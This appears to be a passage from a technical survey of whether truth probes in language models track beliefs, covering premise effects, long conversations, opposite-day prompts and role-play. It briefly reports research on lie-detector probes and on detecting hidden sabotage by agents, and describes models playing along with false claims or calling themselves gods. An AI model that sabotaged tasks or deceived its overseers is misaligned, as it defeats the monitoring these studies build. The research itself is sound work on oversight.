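| Fictional statements that are true in their story | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Random activations | 1.9% | 3.1% | 4.8% |

Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar statements generally disturb beliefs more than familiar fiction does. The probe results clearly support this only for medical treatments. For cities, fiction caused more than twice as many retractions as invented statements did.

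### What the retrained probe measures

In the violin example, the model computes the same activation for the same sentence before and after the retraction, and only the researcher's labels change. The model never treats Norminsk as a real city, so nothing challenges its beliefs. A retraction shows that the statement's activation lies close to the boundary, and that the boundary moves when the researcher relabels another group of statements.

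The bottom row of the table supports this interpretation. The random activations are lists of numbers with roughly the same averages and spread as real ones, but they don't come from any text, so nobody can believe or doubt them. Moving them to the "true" side still caused about as many retractions as invented statements did for medical treatments and word definitions, and more for cities.

Moving the invented statements modelled on real names into the "true" group produced probes that rejected 1,003 true statements the old probes had accepted, but accepted 2,673 that the old ones had rejected. A larger and more varied "true" group would be expected to make a probe accept more statements, so it would be strange to describe this change as a loss of confidence within the model.

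The size of the effect also depends heavily on the probe. With a difference-of-means probe, moving the random activations caused retraction rates of 40% for cities, 54% for medical treatments and 79% for word definitions. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's sensitivity to group averages, not to instability in the models. They are right, but the same explanation could also apply to the much smaller differences in the table.

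The low rates still show that most true statements remain separable from false ones whichever side the third group is on, so the signal doesn't depend on one choice of labels. This is mild evidence against the absent-belief reading for simple facts. It doesn't test the context-bound reading, because the model processed every statement on its own.

### What the prompts add

The prompting experiment does change the model's input. Dies and colleagues put 100 statements from one group before a true statement and asked the model whether that statement was true, false or neither. They counted a retraction if the model chose "true" without the list but another option with it. The table gives the median retraction rates across models for the two subjects with the clearest pattern.

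| Statements in the list | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, spelled like real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, spelled like fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| All fictional statements | 27% | 34% |
| Fictional statements that are true in their story | 17% | 29% |

These effects are very large for lists that have no bearing on the facts. Shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements and a comparison with lists of true statements gave similar rankings, so the mere presence of a list can't explain the ranking. The difference between invented and fictional lists was smaller for medical treatments, where fictional statements were also closest to invented ones in familiarity. That fits the researchers' explanation, though three subjects are too few to establish it.

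A retraction here still need not mean that the model has lost a belief, because answering "neither" counts as a retraction just as answering "false" does. Suppose that after the list a model gives "true" a probability of 0.4, "false" 0.1 and "neither" 0.5. Its choice of "neither" counts as a retraction, but its credence would be 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8 on Hofweber and colleagues' measure, which leaves out evasive replies. After a hundred statements for which "neither" is the right answer, a model might well lean towards that option for the next one.

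Models also have habits in multiple-choice questions that have little to do with the statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found that they tend to overuse one answer, as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct did with "false". A general move away from "true" would produce many retractions and few changes in the other direction. The results roughly fit this pattern. Invented lists caused more retractions than fictional lists but often led models to accept fewer of the true statements they had first rejected. Asking about false statements as well would help test this explanation. If the models also switched from "false" to "neither" on those, the list had changed how they used the options.

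Some retractions may be sensible. Someone who has just read a list of a hundred cities she has never heard of might reasonably wonder whether Székesfehérvár is invented too. A list that includes Bikini Bottom is easier to recognise as fiction and set aside. The retracted statements partly fit this explanation. Dies and colleagues grouped them by their activations and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, suggest what each group had in common. Rare or obscure terms, such as "ptomaine", were a theme in 15 of the 21 models, and ambiguous names, such as Lima in Ohio, were a theme in 10. A model may never have had much of a belief about these. But obscurity would have to be very common to account for half of the statements the models had accepted, and the themes don't show how often models retracted well-known facts.

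The prompting results therefore show that models' *answers* are unstable, which the retrained probes couldn't show, but not whether the underlying attitude changed. Dies and colleagues describe the two sets of results as broadly aligned. For cities, though, the retraction rate for invented statements was about 1% in the probes, lower than for fiction, and about 50% in the prompts, roughly twice the rate for fiction, so the two methods probably measure different things.

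A better comparison would fit a probe on plain statements, freeze it, and apply it to the true statement *after* the list of 100. If the probe still classified the statement as true while the model answered "neither", the list would have changed only the answer. If both the classification and the answer changed, and an equally long list of true statements did not change either, that would be much better evidence that the belief depends on context.

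## Evidence placed before the statement

Truth probes often give different readings for the same statement when other text comes before it. This counts as a failure when the earlier text has no bearing on the statement, since only then should the reading stay the same. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested both cases in *Truth-value judgment in language models* by putting relevant and irrelevant sentences before the same statements.

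### Premises, denials and gibberish

Some of the material came from school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The model read the question, then a premise ("December is during the winter for New York"), then a hypothesis that gave one of the answers. The rest came from SNLI, a set of sentences about pictures. The model couldn't see the pictures, but if it read that four children were playing in water, it could infer that they were wet.

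The text called each premise and each hypothesis either "correct" or "incorrect". The reading for a hypothesis combined the probe's scores for both versions:

p(h) = ½ (p(h⁺) + 1 − p(h⁻))

where h⁺ is the version that calls the hypothesis correct and h⁻ the version that calls it incorrect.

Schouten and colleagues compared the reading without a premise to the readings after an affirmed premise, a denied one, an unrelated one, and one whose letters they had replaced at random. "Fog is made of water droplets" became "Biy ax pxss mh cqbsx kmasluhk", for example. The premise effect is the change that the affirmed premise q⁺ causes:

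PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h)

They defined four kinds of error as fractions of the premise effect. Suppose a probe gives "The children are wet" a reading of 0.5 on its own and 0.8 after the affirmed description. The premise effect is then 0.3. The table gives an invented example of each error.

| Error | Text before "The children are wet" | Reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: gibberish changes the reading | The description in random letters | 0.65 | 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5 |
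| E2: unrelated text changes it | A description of another picture | 0.38 | 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4 |
| E3: a denial acts as support | The description, called incorrect | 0.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33 |
| E4: affirming and denying differ | The description, called incorrect | 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 |

If a model accepts everything in the text as true, its reading should fall when the text denies the premise, which gives an E3 of 0 and an E4 of at least 1. A model that relies on its own view of the premise should be unaffected by whether the text affirms or denies it, so its E4 should be 0. Schouten and colleagues accept either behavior as a legitimate kind of belief, so they don't expect both scores to be low.

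The researchers tested Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning (extra training to follow instructions). At every layer, they fitted probes using logistic regression, difference of means, CCS and a more stable variant of CCS. They trained each type of probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed an affirmed premise.

### When the text is evidence

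These are the results for logistic regression on Llama-2-7B, at the layers with the fewest errors overall. The third and fourth columns give the average reading after an affirmed premise.

| Material | Probe trained on | Hypothesis follows from premise | Hypothesis contradicts premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Hypotheses alone | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 1.15 |
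| Science | Hypotheses after premises | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses alone | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.37 | 1.21 |
| Pictures | Hypotheses after premises | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.61 |

Relevant premises moved the probe readings in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. The picture results are the clearest case of a warranted change, because the description is the model's main source of information about the picture. The science premises are mostly facts the model may already know, and someone already certain of a premise would learn nothing from reading it again. A reminder could still help the model put the facts together, but it would be helping the model reason without giving it new evidence.

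No layer had a probe that classified hypotheses well but ignored the premises. Schouten and colleagues infer that the models don't represent their prior beliefs fully independently of the context. This is consistent with the encoding staying the same while the model's attitude changes, in which case a frozen probe can follow the model as it learns something new.

Denials gave less consistent results. On science questions, the probes trained with premises had an E3 of only 0.08, so a denied premise moved the reading only slightly in the same direction as an affirmed one. On pictures, E3 was 0.44, which means that a denied description still moved the reading almost half as far in the same direction as an affirmed one. That breaks a rule of probability, because if a description guarantees that the children are wet, learning that it is wrong can't make wet children more likely. The shared mention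 of children may have raised the reading. But people rarely deny descriptions at random, so a reader might reasonably guess that only a detail is wrong, and that the picture shows three children in the water instead of four.

### When the text is irrelevant

For probes trained on hypotheses alone, gibberish and unrelated sentences changed the readings 72–96% as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this to 38–56%.

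Part of that improvement may arise because the scores are fractions of the premise effect, which was larger for probes trained with premises. If gibberish always changed a reading by 0.2, E1 would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 when the premise effect grew from 0.25 to 0.4, even though the probe would be just as sensitive to gibberish. The scores also ignore the direction of each change, so random variation counts as much as a consistent shift.

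Some of the "unrelated" science sentences are somewhat related to the question, because the dataset's creators had first picked them out as possibly useful for it. For example, one question is about which parts of the water cycle create sinkholes, and the answer is precipitation and infiltration. One of its unrelated sentences is that more rainfall speeds up chemical weathering, which gives some support to that answer. This can't explain everything, because E2 was 0.96 on pictures, where the unrelated sentence described a different picture.

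Most of the sensitivity to gibberish is probably a real error. An irrelevant sentence could also be evidence about the writer's reliability. If false sentences cluster, as Ravfogel and colleagues argue, the next claim in a text that calls gibberish "correct" might deserve less trust. But Schouten and colleagues' way of combining scores largely removes the effect of this distrust. Suppose h⁺ scores 0.7 and h⁻ scores 0.3, which gives a reading of 0.7. If distrust lowers both scores by 0.1, the reading is still 0.7.

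### Whether the probe or the model is wrong

Schouten and colleagues acknowledge that either could be at fault, but argue that using several kinds of probe makes a flaw in any one of them less important. But the probes all had the same training data, as in the tests on negated sentences, so they could share a flaw.

The models' own answers are better evidence that irrelevant text affects them. When the researchers used the probabilities that Llama-2-7B gave to "correct" and "incorrect" as the next word, E1 and E2 were between 0.88 and 0.96. These scores are also fractions of a fairly small premise effect, but they involve no probe. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on six models in which putting an unrelated passage before a question made them disregard their learned answer in over 60% of cases.

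Some of the error probably comes from the probes too. Adding premises to their training data changed the scores, even though the model stayed the same. None of the probes had irrelevant text in their training data, so they weren't trained to ignore it. A fairer test would use a probe trained on hypotheses that follow both relevant and irrelevant sentences, then test it with new kinds of irrelevant text. It would also check whether the probe's readings and the model's answers change together for each statement, which the published averages can't show.

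### Pushing the premise towards "false"

In a second experiment, Schouten and colleagues changed the activations instead of the text. They shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, using directions from probes trained with premises. They then measured the hypothesis's activations along the same direction.

Readings fell by up to about 10 percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for hypotheses that contradicted it. If the shift had merely carried over from the premise into later words, both readings would have fallen. The model therefore seems to combine the premise's position along the truth direction with the relation between premise and hypothesis.

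This is better evidence of use than accuracy alone, since the model draws on the direction when it processes the next sentence. But the effect is modest compared with that of replacing "correct" with "incorrect" after the premise, which lowered the difference-of-means reading by 26 to 28 points in the same model. The experiment also measured a later reading rather than the model's output, so it doesn't fully meet Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement. Pushing unrelated premises as well would be a useful test. If that also changed the reading of the hypothesis, the direction might partly track how reliable the text is.

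### Text that agrees or conflicts with training

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how the truth direction itself changes when a model reads a passage first. They instructed the model to write a completion that supported a statement or one that refuted it, with and without the passage, and recorded the activation just before it began to write. Whichever completion matched the facts counted as true. For each statement, they defined the truth vector as

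v = a(true completion) − a(false completion)

They then calculated the angle between the vectors with and without the passage, and the ratio of their squared lengths. A ratio above 1 means the passage moved the two completions further apart.

In all four models, the angle between the two vectors was almost 90 degrees in early layers and much smaller in the middle ones. It then usually levelled off, but in three models it grew again when the passage contradicted what the model was supposed to have learned in training. Conflicting passages consistently produced larger angles than agreeing ones.

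The table compares these passages with five kinds of random text, from strings of letters to passages about other statements. The angles show how many degrees more these passages turned the vector in the last layer than random text did. A negative number means random text turned the vector more.

| Model | Extra turn, conflicting | Extra turn, agreeing | Length ratio, conflicting | Length ratio, agreeing |
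|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 to 22.4 | −10.3 to 2.5 | 1.20 | 1.34 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 12.5 to 16.7 | 0.1 to 4.9 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.8 to 8.5 | −9.1 to −1.5 | 0.98 | 1.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.0 to 4.9 | −3.1 to 1.7 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

The measurements don't depend on which completion is true, even though the result resembles how a believer should behave, reconsidering a belief when a passage contradicts it but not when one agrees. For a true statement, the vector is "support minus refute", and for a false one it is "refute minus support". The passage doesn't change the label, so relabelling a statement reverses both of its vectors and leaves their lengths and the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues would have got the same table if every label had been wrong. They measured how a passage changes the difference between preparing to support a statement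 and preparing to refute it.

That difference could include a change in the model's belief about the statement, but the angle alone can't establish this. Suppose the vector has a component of 3 for the instruction and 1 for the model's belief. If the passage reverses that belief, (3, 1) becomes (3, −1), a turn of about 37°. A change of 2.4 in a third component unrelated to truth would turn the original vector by the same angle.

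The comparison has two further problems. The passages came from a dataset built around GPT-4's knowledge, and the much smaller models in this study may never have learned the facts that the passages contradict. The researchers also kept only statements for which a model obeyed all four instructions. Llama followed the instructions only 51% of the time when the prompt contained a conflicting passage, so the remaining statements may not be typical.

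*Simulated Adoption*, by Zhang and Lin (2026), draws a stronger conclusion from similar geometry. They gave three models false "discoveries" and analysed only the cases where a model switched from the right answer to the wrong one. The change in the last token's activation was nearly perpendicular to the direction for the right answer, with average cosines between −0.06 and −0.15. Zhang and Lin conclude that the models only simulate accepting the claim and keep their old knowledge intact. But a sincere change of mind could look the same, because the directions for two different answers are usually nearly perpendicular, so a model can move towards a new answer without moving directly away from the old one.

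Bao and colleagues point out that a model can acceptably follow a false passage when asked to report what the passage says, but not when asked to state the facts. A probe reading that changes with the passage could therefore be right in one task and wrong in the other.

### How far a reading should move

Schouten and colleagues can tell whether a reading moved in the right direction, but not whether it moved by the right amount. That requires evidence whose strength is known, such as coin tosses. After k heads in n tosses, an observer who began with no preference among the possible rates of heads should expect heads next with probability

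(k + 1) / (n + 2)

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the results of 64 coin tosses, either as a full list or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses, usually 16, and calculated how many new tosses would carry the same weight with the model as the original evidence. The number should be 64 for both formats, but it ranged from 20 to 53 for lists and from 9 to 151 for counts. Larger models were no closer to 64.

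An error of this size changes the prediction. If 32 of the first 64 tosses and 12 of the next 16 were heads, the probability of heads should be 0.55, but a model that treated the first 64 tosses as 20 would predict about 0.61. Li and colleagues measured the models' predictions, so these errors come from the models, not from a probe. When the models first wrote out the counts as part of their reasoning, they treated the 64 tosses as 58 to 67 in both formats.

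Stronger models also misjudge real evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and other models a series of biology results and asked after each one how likely a hypothesis was. On average, the models raised their estimates after supporting results, lowered them after opposing ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. But they tended to overreact, and the order of the results affected their estimates even though it shouldn't have.

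In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) had models recommend flights to a user whose preferences the models had to infer from earlier choices. The researchers trained probes to read the beliefs an ideal observer would have before and after the latest choice. In a model trained to imitate that observer's recommendations, the probes' readings came fairly close to the ideal beliefs, and the order of the evidence made no significant difference. In the original model, the probes recovered almost nothing of those beliefs.

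These probes show that the model holds the information needed to work out the ideal beliefs, but not that it shares them. A closer match between a decoded belief and the ideal one also didn't predict choices closer to the ideal. However, copying this model's internal beliefs into a model trained only on users' actual choices improved the second model's recommendations, so the information did affect what the models did.

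## Long conversations

In a conversation, researchers may apply a probe to activations several messages after a false claim, a problem that comes from where they take the reading. A long conversation can also change which claims a model is willing to make, and this problem may come from the model itself.

### When the lie isn't last

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) studied the first problem in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*. They took 5,202 true and false statements on six topics, mostly the ones Bürger and colleagues had used, and turned each into short conversations in three styles, all ending with an assistant making the claim. They also made a longer version of each conversation that continues with unrelated small talk after the claim. They call every false claim a lie, although they prepared the assistant's replies in advance and no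 model intended to deceive.

They ran the conversations through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct and recorded the last token's activations in layers 12 to 20. They tested each probe on a topic that was not in its training data. They also subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, so a probe couldn't fail just because a new format had moved all its scores up or down.

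Probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short conversations, particularly in Ministral, but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format instead of plain statements made no real difference, and Bürger and colleagues' method also failed. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens worried that they had too few examples for activations of 4,096 numbers, so they reran some tests using only the 100 directions along which the training data varied most. The scores improved slightly, but the pattern stayed the same.

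### Why the position matters

Attention gives each token a weighted sum of information from the tokens up to that point:

new information = Σ αᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the information available from token i, and the weights αᵢ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the end of a claim contributes +4 along the truth direction if the claim is true and −4 if it is false. If the claim gets a weight of 0.5 at the last token of the conversation, its contribution there is +2 or −2, which a probe can easily separate. If the last token belongs to a remark about the weather and the claim gets a weight of only 0.02, the contribution is +0.08 or −0.08. Ordinary variation between conversations could easily hide a gap that small.

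Ichmoukhamedov and Martens suggest that small talk weakens attention to the lie in this way because whether Paris is in Italy rarely helps to predict the next word about the weather. They plotted the activations on the plane in which those from short conversations varied most. Activations from longer conversations covered a much smaller area of that plane, and the probe's boundary no longer separated the true conversations from the false ones.

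However, the information about the claim is still in the model. Attention never moves information backwards, so adding small talk after the claim can't change the activations at the claim's last token, and a probe applied there would give the same score in the short and long versions of a conversation. The collapse is therefore no evidence that the model lost or changed a belief. The one-state premise also only requires a belief to be active where it matters, and by the end of the small talk the claim no longer matters to the text.

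Researchers can easily read a probe at the end of a claim in an experiment, because they know which sentence to check. Someone monitoring real conversations usually doesn't know this, so it would be convenient if the last token of the conversation reflected everything before it.

### Asking the model to look back

As a remedy, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens tried ending every conversation with the same key phrase, which asked the model to judge the conversation for truth and lies. With the phrase added, probes trained on short conversations did much better on long ones. This held for all three formats and both models, though transfer between the short formats sometimes became slightly worse.

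Part of the gain came from ending every conversation with the same words. A control phrase that asked the model to count the letters in the conversation also helped, but consistently less than the key phrase.

The key phrase also changes what the probe measures. Without it, the probe depends on whatever trace of the claim the model carried forward. Adding the phrase can prompt the model to go back and judge the conversation, and the probe may be reading that judgment. Poulis and colleagues found a similar effect when they put "Is the following correct?" before single statements. This may be an advantage for a lie detector, but a good score then shows what the model can work out when asked, not what was active in the model during the small talk.

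Later results with questions of this kind are mixed. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a probe that reads the yes-or-no answer to a question about whether the model lied in its last message. Its median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest replies equal weight, was 0.82 across the models tested. Asking about honesty or truthfulness instead gave 0.79, so the exact wording mattered little overall. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports the effect of adding "Did you respond truthfully?" and the answer "Yes" before reading the probe. This improved detection for Llama a lot on one dataset, a little on another and not at all on a third, but made it worse for Qwen.

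The approach can work on much longer material when the training data are varied enough. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts. They detected hidden sabotage in long agent sessions with an AUROC of 0.987 by adding a question after each step.

### Scoring both answers

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a new question at the end of each conversation and read the activation at the answer. This avoided the problem of position, because any change in the reading had to come from the earlier conversation, not from the distance between the claim and the probe. They work at Google DeepMind and mainly studied its largest Gemma 3 model, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

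The yes/no questions were of two types. Generic questions have answers that shouldn't depend on the conversation, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Topical questions are about the subject of the conversation. One topical question for a conversation about machine consciousness was "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective conscious experiences).

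A language model wrote the questions and then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. This made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so a probe could not do well just by detecting the word "yes". The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand.

They gave the model each question with both answers in turn and read the activation at "Yes" or "No". The probe could therefore score the answer the model would have given and also the one it would have rejected. To summarise the scores, they calculated

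margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's total before it becomes a probability, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q and a⁻ is the other answer. The sum runs over all the questions in a set. The next table is an invented example with two questions.

| Question | Factual answer | Scores before the conversation (factual, other) | Difference | Scores after it (factual, other) | Difference |
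|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you experience qualia? | No | 2.0, −1.5 | 3.5 | −2.0, −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Do you lack subjective experiences? | Yes | 1.0, −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.5, −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Margin | | | 5.0 | | −2.0 |

After the conversation, all four scores are negative, so a probe with its cutoff at 0 would classify both answers to both questions as "not factual". The margin removes this general shift and shows that the ranking has also reversed. The margin was useful in the real consciousness conversation, where the scores for all answers moved somewhat towards "not factual".

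Because the margin is a sum, a few large reversals can outweigh many small differences in the other direction. A negative margin therefore means that the reading is inverted for the set as a whole, but not necessarily for every question in it.

### Opposite day

In a preliminary test, Lampinen and colleagues fitted a probe on generic questions with no earlier text. They then tested it after a short exchange in which a user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model plays along in two examples, agreeing that the Earth is larger than the sun and placing the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. Although the exchange was written by hand, it reduced Gemma's own accuracy on general facts from 99% to 11.8%.

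The probe's readings changed too. The gap between factual and other answers shrank after the instruction, and the two groups reversed order after the examples. The readings of a probe for answers to ethical questions also reversed. Qwen3-14B showed both results, though with more noise.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that their probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give, since in an ordinary chat that is usually the factual answer. For the rest of their experiments, they trained probes on generic questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, and labelled the answers by the real facts in both cases.

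The earlier formula for a user who expects falsehoods, where a is literal truth and b is the expected reply, shows why this should help. It places factual answers at a + b in an ordinary chat and at a − b on opposite day, so averaging the two cancels out the expected reply. In Ying and colleagues' joint training, literal truth cancelled out instead.

This precaution rules out a probe that only tracks the expected answer. The new probe could still be affected by other things that change over a conversation, because opposite day was the only inverted setting in its training data.

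### Consciousness and chakras

The main experiments used two conversations. In one, which Shanahan and Singler published in 2024, a user talks with a language model about whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both, Lampinen and colleagues replaced the original model's name with "Gemma" and presented the text as if Gemma had written the replies.

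The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margin for topical questions fell below zero in both, so the probe now ranked the factual answers below the others. Gemma's own answers changed in much the same way:

| Questions | No earlier text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
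| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

Gemma got every one of these questions about chakras wrong. A model that was merely confused would have got about half of them right, so Gemma was giving the answers that fitted the conversation. Its answers about its own identity also became less accurate, perhaps because the model in the conversation had claimed to be a god.

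For the consciousness questions, Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the factual answer to whether Gemma experiences qualia, and not everyone would agree. Relabelling the answers would change the reversal's direction, from negative to positive instead of positive to negative, but would not remove it. The chakra questions, whose answers are less disputed, show the same reversal.

The choice of layer may have made the general facts look slightly steadier than they were. Lampinen and colleagues picked the layer where the probe best classified held-out generic questions, including in the target conversations, so they were unlikely to choose a layer where those questions also flipped. But a separate analysis of the layers at the end of each conversation showed the same ordering in every layer where factuality was readable, starting about a third of the way through the model. The reversal also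 lasted into the later layers, so picking too early a layer can't explain it.

Here too, the probe gave similar results with or without the extra training on opposite day, in both conversations. If the topical readings had flipped only because the probe tracked the expected answer, as it did on opposite day, the extra training should have made them flip much less.

Burns and colleagues' label-free method also reversed on topical questions. But after a conversation it was often worse than chance even on general facts, so its results on those facts can't serve as a stable comparison.

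### Live conversations, arguments and stories

Gemma might have reacted oddly to replies it would never have written. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues reran the consciousness conversation with Gemma writing its own replies, changing the user's messages only where those replies required it. The topical readings flipped in a similar way.

They then had a large model write an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. When they replayed this to Gemma, the readings started swinging back and forth after a few turns, depending on which side Gemma was playing. Nothing either side said could be strong enough evidence to justify changing one's mind with every message.

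A change of role could also undo some of the effect. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added a message in which the user says the model has been under evaluation and asks it to review its replies. In the scripted response, the model calls them misleading. The topical margin moved back towards the factual answers but didn't return above zero.

The same message unexpectedly reduced the margin for general facts, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that playing a critic of its own replies might make the model less confident overall. The probe's margin can therefore shrink considerably without a matching change in the answers.

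When a user asked for a science-fiction story and the model's reply contained one, the readings changed much less than they did in the conversations. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun hardly changed them. A story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the tested model's name changed them more.

False claims in the text are therefore not enough to flip the readings. But the stories differed from the conversations in more than their fictional frame. A story has a narrator and characters, while in the conversations the assistant makes the claims over several turns. The sun story also had its own set of questions. To isolate the effect of the frame, researchers could use the chakras conversation word for word and vary only whether the user introduces it as a scene from a play.

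### Larger models and steering

The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little. Lampinen and colleagues think larger models may adapt more readily to what they read, but they say the smallest model may also be worse at processing a long context. If it couldn't follow the conversation, its steady readings wouldn't be evidence of firmer beliefs. The tests also covered only three sizes from one model family, so it is hard to say what would happen in today's much more capable models.

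The conversation tests couldn't be repeated in Qwen3-14B because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly with no earlier text. That is about the same as guessing, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering. They couldn't use the directions from their main experiments because those came from activations at the answer, when the model had already given it. They therefore fitted new directions at the token just before the answer to predict whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no".

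Pushing towards "yes" made Gemma answer "yes" more often when there was no earlier text, and it had a similar effect after the consciousness conversation. But after the chakras conversation, the same push made Gemma answer "no" more often to the questions about chakras.

One explanation is that the direction's meaning had changed. Another follows from Herrmann and Levinstein's point that the effect of a belief depends on what the model is trying to do. If the push makes the model represent "yes" as the correct answer, an honest assistant would say "yes", but a character that gets every chakra question wrong would say "no". The direction would then still have its original meaning, and only the model's use of it would have changed.

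The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also used different directions from the main experiments, so it doesn't show whether the flipped readings at the answer affect the model's behavior. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they don't know what mechanism causes the flips.

### A role or a changed belief

The steady readings on general facts suggest that the probe did not fail completely. A long conversation can make a probe useless by changing the format or moving the activations far from its training data, but either change should also have disrupted the readings for sound in space.

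These results don't rule out that a probe tracks what the current speaker would accept as true, rather than what the model itself takes to be true. For general facts, the two would agree before and after the chakras conversation, since even someone who believes in chakras knows that sound can't travel through a vacuum. For claims about chakras, they would differ. Such a probe could also pass the opposite-day test, because someone playing that game still knows the real answers. Its output would change with the side taken in an argument, but only slightly in response to a story whose narrator doesn't claim that it is true. This explanation fits nearly all the results.

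The absent-belief interpretation is plausible only for some of the questions. Before the conversations, Gemma answered 99% of general facts correctly but only 77.8% of the chakra questions, so its views were probably weakest on the questions whose probe readings flipped. A conversation about something the model knows well could separate the effect of weak beliefs from that of relevance to the conversation. For example, the model could play a character who insists that sound travels through space. If the probe readings about sound then flipped while those about chakras held, weak initial beliefs couldn't be the explanation.

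An inverted reading also doesn't show that the factual answer has disappeared from the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) illustrates this with a simple game in which one probe reads the truth backwards while another reads it correctly from the same activations. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day training used only one inverted context. Adding several conversations on other topics to the training data, labelled by the real facts, would show whether some direction still separates true answers about chakras from false ones.

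Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model is playing a role and that its representations reorganise to fit that role, and they are reluctant to describe the change as one of belief. The swings during the argument support this interpretation, because on most accounts a belief should last longer than one message. The partial recovery after the request for a review also supports it.

They also cite the similar results from live and replayed conversations, but this is weaker support. A transformer computes the same activations from the same text whoever wrote it, so if a live conversation could change a model's beliefs, a replayed one should be able to as well.

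Playing a role doesn't always have such a large effect on truth probes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, prompting a model to speak as a historical figure changed its answers but barely changed the probe's readings. The difference might come from the length of the conversations, the topics, or where the researchers read the activations. In the historical experiments, the statement being probed was in the user's message, whereas in Lampinen and colleagues' work it was the model's own answer.

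That last difference matters because the test question is part of the conversation, and Lampinen and colleagues note that asking it may change the role the model is playing. Their results also come from a small number of conversations, since each one needs its own set of questions, and the study covered few concepts besides factuality.

A conversation could also change a model's actions, as well as its answers and probe readings. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a belief shift as a change in what a model says it believes or in which of several actions it chooses. Suppose that after the chakras conversation a model had to choose between booking a doctor and a chakra healer for a sick user. If it still booked the doctor, it would be acting on the view it held before the conversation, even though its answers and the probe's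 readings had both reversed.

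## Role-play

A single instruction such as "You are Charles Darwin" can change a model's answers as much as a long conversation can. So researchers can compare the same model in and out of a role, using many more characters and claims than Lampinen and colleagues' conversations covered.

### Darwin and the aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five generic characters, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a language model wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have accepted (era-believed) and 120 false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected (era-false). One of Darwin's era-believed claims is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Because both groups are false, a probe that tracked only the facts should treat them alike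 whatever role the probed model is playing.

The researchers fitted their probe to Marks and Tegmark's plain statements. When they put held-out statements into the chat format, the frozen probe had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. The format still moved all the scores up or down together, so the researchers compared changes instead of raw scores:

gap = change for era-believed claims − change for era-false claims

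If the role lowers the scores of era-believed claims by 1 and those of era-false claims by 1.9, the gap is 0.9, even though both groups look more false than before. The table gives the average gaps for Llama at layer 56.

| Method | What the model received | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | A description of the character, the period and what the character knew | 0.86 |
| Examples | 32 biographical questions and answers that never name the character | 0.46 |
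| Fine-tuning | Training on 300 answers in character | 0.93 |
| Character training | Training on the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions | 0.56 |

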